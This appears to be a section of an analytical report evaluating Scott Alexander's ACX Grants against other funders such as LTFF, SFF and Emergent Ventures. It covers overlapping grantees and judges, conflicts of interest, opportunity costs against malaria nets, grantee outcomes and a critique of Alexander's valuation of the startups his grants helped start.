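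By the 2024 round, Alexander's stronger reason for avoiding AI was that he couldn't judge it. He suggested that the alignment applicants he had passed over try OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, but OpenAI disbanded the team behind that program a few months later. In 2025 Habryka, Sydney von Arx and Jake Mendel served as his AI evaluators, so his lack of expertise was no longer much of an obstacle.

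LTFF's closure ended the promise, but money is still available. In the discussion under the grantmaking.ai announcement, one person answering applicants' questions thought there was more funding than great applications. In announcing the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds cites an estimate that new AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity, and argues that organisations able to use such sums will be scarcer than the money. If that is right, Alexander can still send ordinary alignment research to other funders. The case for relying on other funders is much weaker for someone like Ashby, who had no organisation and no settled plan, because plentiful AI money does not help an applicant whom every fund finds awkward to fund.

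The abundance may not last either. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold who now works on Manifund, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value within two years (Chen 2026). One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. Alexander's own contribution to ACX Grants also comes from AI stocks, so a crash would shrink the program just when AI safety researchers most needed another funder.

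### Shared grantees and shared judges

At least four ACX winners also received money from Emergent Ventures or the FTX Future Fund.

| ACX grantee | ACX grant | Other funder | Who paid first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Sklar's team, later Confirm Labs | $100,000, 2021 | FTX Future Fund | ACX Grants |
| Manifold | $20,000, 2021 | FTX Future Fund | ACX Grants |
| Africa Urban Lab, Zanzibar | $100,000, 2024 | Emergent Ventures | ACX Grants |
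| "EN", work in Nigeria on viruses that kill bacteria | $60,000, 2024 | Emergent Ventures | Emergent Ventures |

The true number is probably higher, because ACX Grants often names a person where SFF names an organisation or its charitable host, and some ACX winners are anonymous. One anonymous winner, a computer scientist, received $5,000 in 2021 to interview for professorships and now leads AI safety research at a university. Of the four in the table, only Sklar's team moved into AI safety, and it did so after both grants.

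ACX Grants paid first in three of the four cases, which makes simple duplication less likely and means that a shared grantee is weak evidence against ACX Grants. The other program may have become interested only because Alexander's money let the project start and produce early results.

The overlap between the programs is easier to see among their judges than among their grantees. Habryka explained grantmaking to Alexander in 2021 and, with Bergal and the rest of LTFF, took over his AI grant applications. He also helped build the software that SFF uses, evaluated AI proposals for ACX Grants in 2025 and launched Lightcone Commons in 2026. Alexander has been an SFF recommender. Chen won an ACX grant as a founder of Manifold, later evaluated applications for the program and now advises grantmaking.ai. Anton Makiievskyi, the donor behind grantmaking.ai's opening round, also gave to ACX Grants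 in 2024 and 2025.

Close ties between funders help good proposals get passed from one to another, but they also make a second application less useful to someone the first judge misunderstood. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 40% of good projects. Three independent judges would all reject a good project only about 6% of the time, but if one person advises all three funders and they follow the advice, the figure stays at 40%. The actual risk is smaller, because Alexander makes his own final decisions and Lightcone Commons lets donors follow many different evaluators.

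Emergent Ventures is the most independent of the programs in this respect. Cowen gave Alexander advice and publicity for the first round of ACX Grants, but Cowen chooses his own winners and disagrees with most of the other funders about AI risk. He may therefore independently assess an applicant whom the AI safety funders have misjudged, provided the case for the project doesn't depend on fear of extinction.

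## How well has grantmaking through a blog worked?

Manifold is probably the clearest case of a project that exists because of ACX Grants. One of its founders wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the idea came to them while reading Alexander's posts about prediction markets, and that the 2021 grant competition was the first thing they chose to work on together. The startup investor Y Combinator turned them down in early December, but they built a first version by Christmas. When Alexander linked to it in his list of winners, hundreds of users arrived at once. The $20,000 grant may have mattered less to them than the deadline and the publicity.

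Austin Chen, another of the founders, wrote in 2026 that a grants program needs money, taste (the ability to pick good people and ideas), dealflow (the stream of opportunities that reaches a funder), hustle (chasing everyone until the grant is paid) and trust. Readers supply most of the money and applicants for ACX Grants, and they trust Alexander because he has blogged for about twenty years.

Chen thinks charitable funders neglect dealflow in particular. Startup investors host podcasts and sponsor events so that founders will come to them first, while charitable funders often just post a call for applications. A popular blog advertises all year, as those investors do. Chen helps run ACX Grants, so he is not neutral, but the numbers support his view. The 2025 round drew almost exactly as many applications as the 2021 round, and about 100 people offered expert help that Alexander turned out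 not to need.

Other funders also depend on trust in particular people. LTFF was backed by a charity, but its managers closed it when they stepped back because donors had trusted them to spend the money well, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had evaluated LTFF, but it says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it won't rely on that evaluation for the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope. ACX Grants would be even harder to hand over, because a successor could not take over Alexander's readership.

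### One readership and one person's taste

A program that advertises on one blog mostly gets applications from that blog's readers. In 2022 a commenter suggested asking aid workers and long-term travellers to name people abroad who could do a lot with a grant but would never think of applying. Some winners were already far from the usual funders. Luca De Leo, an Argentine who wanted to start in AI safety, told Alexander he was 90% sure that filling in the form was the most pivotal thing he would ever do. An anonymous donor paid for his grant, and by 2025 he ran the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. Emergent Ventures probably has the same weakness, since Cowen also announces it on his blog. LTFF and SFF probably drew on an even narrower group, people already involved in effective altruism or AI safety.

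Critics of Alexander's taste disagree about what is wrong with it. One commenter objected to the $60,000 for Alice Evans, the professor studying gender norms, arguing that ACX Grants had no special ability to find an established academic with a fashionable subject, and that Cowen had already funded her. Another thought Alexander should have trusted his own guesses more, because a committee of experts would choose much the same projects as existing foundations.

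One of the 2024 grants went to the Far Out Initiative, which studies a mutation that seems to turn off suffering. Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 316* that it drew more attention, both positive and negative, than any other grant in the round. By the end of the year, its acting chief executive and several colleagues had left, and the team had given up its plan for a quick therapy. Several members still thought the grant had been worthwhile. Alexander admits in *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* that he made some of the 2021 grants because they were cool, made him look cool or suited his politics.

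Emergent Ventures depends at least as much on one person's taste as ACX Grants does. LTFF had several managers, but they faced similar complaints. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum cited $100,000 for six months of a video game developer's time as an example of poor judgement by LTFF and a sister fund. Several judges can also share a bias. Another writer on the forum counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams, and suspected that this was why the teams funded so much research. Alexander, by contrast, has supported lobbyists in every round.

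He also favours good writers. In the 2025 review on Astral Codex Ten, he reported that applicants whose writing impressed him usually turned out to be good bets, though he admitted this conclusion was self-serving. The evidence is weak, because he learned about most projects from what the grantees wrote, and a good writer can make a mediocre year sound better. The founder of the mosquito-drone company, by contrast, had the impression that investors wanted polished slides and good communicators, while ACX Grants gave more weight to obsession with a problem. LTFF, SFF and Emergent Ventures also choose largely from written applications, so they have some of the same bias.

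### When other funders copy the choice

A small grant can help a project raise much more money. When Alexander published one-year updates in 2022, the group developing the deworming drug had received a further $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Legal Impact for Chickens, which sues farms over cruelty, had raised $800,000, more than ten times its ACX grant. Several other grantees had won large grants from the FTX Future Fund. Alexander thought this later funding might be the program's most important result, since it exceeded what he had granted, but he could only hope that his approval had helped grantees get it. If it did, his approval of a weak project could also attract other funders. That risk is probably greater in AI safety, where the same few people advise several funders.

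Some applicants want ACX Grants' approval but no money. In *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, Alexander looked for a good rule for handling them but didn't find one. Approval costs nothing, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits would favor giving it to everyone, which would make it worthless. He considered limiting approval-only awards to a tenth of the number of grants. He also considered giving them only to projects that deserved at least $10,000, but then approval alone would be harder to win than a $5,000 grant.

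### Grants to the program's own evaluators

Two of the 2025 grants went to people who evaluate applications for the program. Misha Gurevich, a friend of Alexander's, received $50,000 with two colleagues to manufacture lamps that kill airborne germs. Nuño Sempere received $50,000 for Sentinel, a team that forecasts disasters and plans responses. The two grants make up 6% of the money on the list. Alexander disclosed both conflicts on Astral Codex Ten and, because of them, shared the cost of the grants with an outside funder.

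The outside funder is a check only if they judged the projects independently, and Alexander did not explain how they decided. The other evaluators may also have found it awkward to give a colleague a low score. Alexander could ask some of the volunteers he did not use to judge such cases. Two more of the 2025 evaluators, Chen and the drug developer Trevor Klee, were past grantees, so they had reason to think well of the program.

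Avoiding conflicts of interest can also prevent applicants from getting a fair hearing. In 2021 Alexander found a promising application from someone he had recently dated. He wrote that he couldn't evaluate it because they were dating, but the applicant replied that they no longer considered the two of them to be dating.

LTFF's managers and SFF's recommenders often worked in the small field they were funding, so conflicts of interest were at least as likely there as at ACX Grants. Cowen has no panel of evaluators to favour, but no colleague could overrule him if he favoured a friend.

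### What else the money could have done

GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation can save a life for about $5,000. At that price, the $1.5 million in the first ACX round could have saved about 300 people, and the $3 million in the first two rounds about 600. The same calculation gives about 7,000 people for LTFF's grants over nine years, and nearly as many for SFF's 2025 round alone. This criticism therefore applies to all five programs.

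Alexander replies that GiveWell mostly looks for stable projects that can grow, so small grants for research, activism and new organisations might do better. Staff at large foundations also told him that they had more trouble finding good opportunities than finding money.

Running ACX Grants also takes up Scott Alexander's time. One commenter told him to leave grantmaking to someone else, arguing that his posts influence thousands of capable people and that he was unlikely to be as good at running a grants program as he is at writing.

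### What became of the first two rounds

Most of the evidence comes from the grantees themselves. In 2022 they rated their progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected, and the average was 6.5. Alexander thought they might have underestimated their chances when applying, exaggerated their progress, or really done better than expected. The ratings did not predict later results well.

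| Project | Own rating, 2022 | Situation in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth Teams, economic advice to Rwanda | 6 | helped create 2,000 jobs; expanded to Tanzania, Malawi and two Indian states |
| RaDVaC, open-source vaccines | 6 | mostly fizzled out, in Alexander's judgement |
| Seeds of Science, a journal | 6 | closed |
| Land valuation, later Valuebase | 8 | had raised $14 million |
| Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts | 8 | online, occasionally maintained |
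| Software to check drug trials | 10 | team had moved to AI safety |

The June 2025 review on Astral Codex Ten covers 73 grants, including two that outside donors paid for. Seventeen grantees sent no new update, in some cases because the request went to spam. Alexander filled some of the gaps from websites and news, but found nothing about a guide to achieving political change or a campaign to change how states return runaway teenagers. A few grantees asked him to keep their progress private. People whose projects have failed are probably less willing to reply, so the missing projects may have done worse than the rest.

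One of the best-measured successes was an online course in newborn care, which more than 11,000 Nigerian health workers had completed. An evaluation found that birth attendants gave better care after taking it, and Alexander estimated that it had saved between a few dozen and a few hundred lives. Innovate Animal Ag promoted machines that detect a chick's sex inside the egg, so hatcheries don't have to kill newly hatched males. The group cited outside estimates that its work had brought American adoption forward by more than seven years, which would eventually spare over 2 billion chicks.

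Alexander was most impressed with the lobbyists. He thought Good Ancestors' influence on the Australian government went a substantial way towards justifying the cost of the whole program. But he worried that lobbyists are unusually good at sounding successful and that politicians like to please people. Other grantmakers had told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing harm by taking attention from better ones.

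He was less sure about the scientists, who could show him published papers but not what had changed because of them.

Two grantees returned their money. One had found that a brain study would take more work than ACX Grants could fund, and the other was unable to accept a grant for an imaging platform. Success was sometimes hard to define. One grantee campaigned for Seattle to adopt approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival system on the ballot, and voters chose that instead. Alexander wasn't sure whether this counted as a success, but he included the new system in his list of grantees' accomplishments.

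The measured results probably don't match the 600 lives that malaria nets could have saved, so the case for the program depends heavily on benefits to animals and on political change. One grantee is campaigning for a bill that would create a ten-year pilot of tax credits for people who donate a kidney to a stranger. Alexander thought the law could save more than 1,000 lives a year, or about 10,000 over the decade. At that rate, the grant would have to raise the bill's chance of passing by six percentage points to match the nets. Less than one point would be enough if the law saved 100,000 lives, the top of the campaigners' estimate. Prediction markets put the bill's chance at 45% in June 2025. By October, they put its chance of passing that year at 25%.

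### Did credentials predict success?

Alexander was disappointed to find that people with impressive credentials usually did better than small, scrappy startups. His main example was Innovate Animal Ag, whose founder had gone to Yale and worked at Google. Several promising readers with interesting ideas floundered, although Manifold started out much like them and succeeded. He also noticed that the most successful grantees worked fast. Manifold's founders once built something he needed before some other teams had answered his email about it.

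One commenter replied that Alexander could judge applicants with credentials more accurately, so he funded fewer bad ones. The winners with credentials would then do better even if credentials predicted little among applicants as a whole. These winners were also the most likely to get funding elsewhere, and Innovate Animal Ag already had funding from Open Philanthropy. Its founder answered that about 90% of the usual animal welfare donors would not fund a group that works with the farming industry, and that the group had hired several people through the blog.

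### Alexander's estimate of value

Alexander also estimated the value of the first two rounds. He put the startups that came out of ACX Grants at about $50 million. Very early investors usually get about 5% of a company, so an investor in his place would hold a stake worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to projects trying to become startups. If the other four-fifths did equally well, they were worth four times as much, or $10 million, for a total of $12.5 million on $3 million spent.

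The $50 million comes from a footnote about three companies. Alexander values Manifold at $22 million and Klee's Highway Pharmaceuticals at $5 million. The third, Valuebase, estimates land values for property taxes, and he wrote that the $14 million it had raised suggested a value "in the mid 9 digits". That means several hundred million dollars, far more than the $50–100 million he gives for all three together. He may have meant eight digits, or around $50 million, but that would make Valuebase the most valuable of the three, and he says Manifold is. Elsewhere in the review he describes Valuebase as worth $14 million, which would make Manifold the most valuable but bring the total to only $41 million. Klee commented that Valuebase was probably worth three to five times what it had raised.

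| Value of Valuebase | Three companies together | 5% stake | Implied value of charitable grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $27M | $1.4M | $5.4M |
| $14M, the amount raised | $41M | $2.1M | $8.2M |
| $42–70M, Klee's guess | $69–97M | $3.5–4.9M | $14–19M |
| $500M, "mid 9 digits" | $527M | $26M | $105M |

If Manifold also turned out to be worthless, the charitable grants would be worth only $1 million by this method, and the program would have lost money. Alexander chose the low end of his range partly because the valuations were old and Manifold had struggled to find revenue.

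The 5% is probably too high, because an early investor's share shrinks whenever the company sells new shares. If a company sells a fifth of itself in each of two later rounds, 5% becomes 3.2%, and the $2.5 million becomes $1.6 million. ACX Grants took no shares in these companies, so the stake is only a way of measuring success.

The final step produces most of the estimated value and has the least evidence behind it. It assumes that a grant for breeding beetles or lobbying a government does as well as a grant to a startup, without using any information about the charitable projects. Alexander noted that the result might be too high because one company contributed so much, or too low because most grantees aimed to do good, not to make money. He treated the result as a sanity check, and it shouldn't be used for more than that.

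### Evidence about the other programs

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is an outside review of LTFF's early grants. Sempere investigated each project mainly from public information, without contacting many people. This avoids flattering accounts by grantees but misses anything they never published. Sempere later became an ACX evaluator and received two ACX grants, the first for Metaforecast.

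SFF's recommenders judge the earlier speculation grants, but usually within months, before most projects can show results. Cowen briefly announces Emergent Ventures winners at the start of their work. A review after three years would be a poor test of his program, because he hopes that some of the teenagers he funds will do important things decades later. The FTX regranting program closed before its staff could learn what most of its grants had achieved.

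A better test of any of these programs would include the applicants it rejected. One commenter on the 2025 review suggested asking unsuccessful applicants whether their projects had made progress without an ACX grant. It would be most useful to compare the projects Alexander narrowly chose to fund with those he narrowly rejected. If both groups did equally well, his money and publicity probably made little difference to projects near the cutoff.
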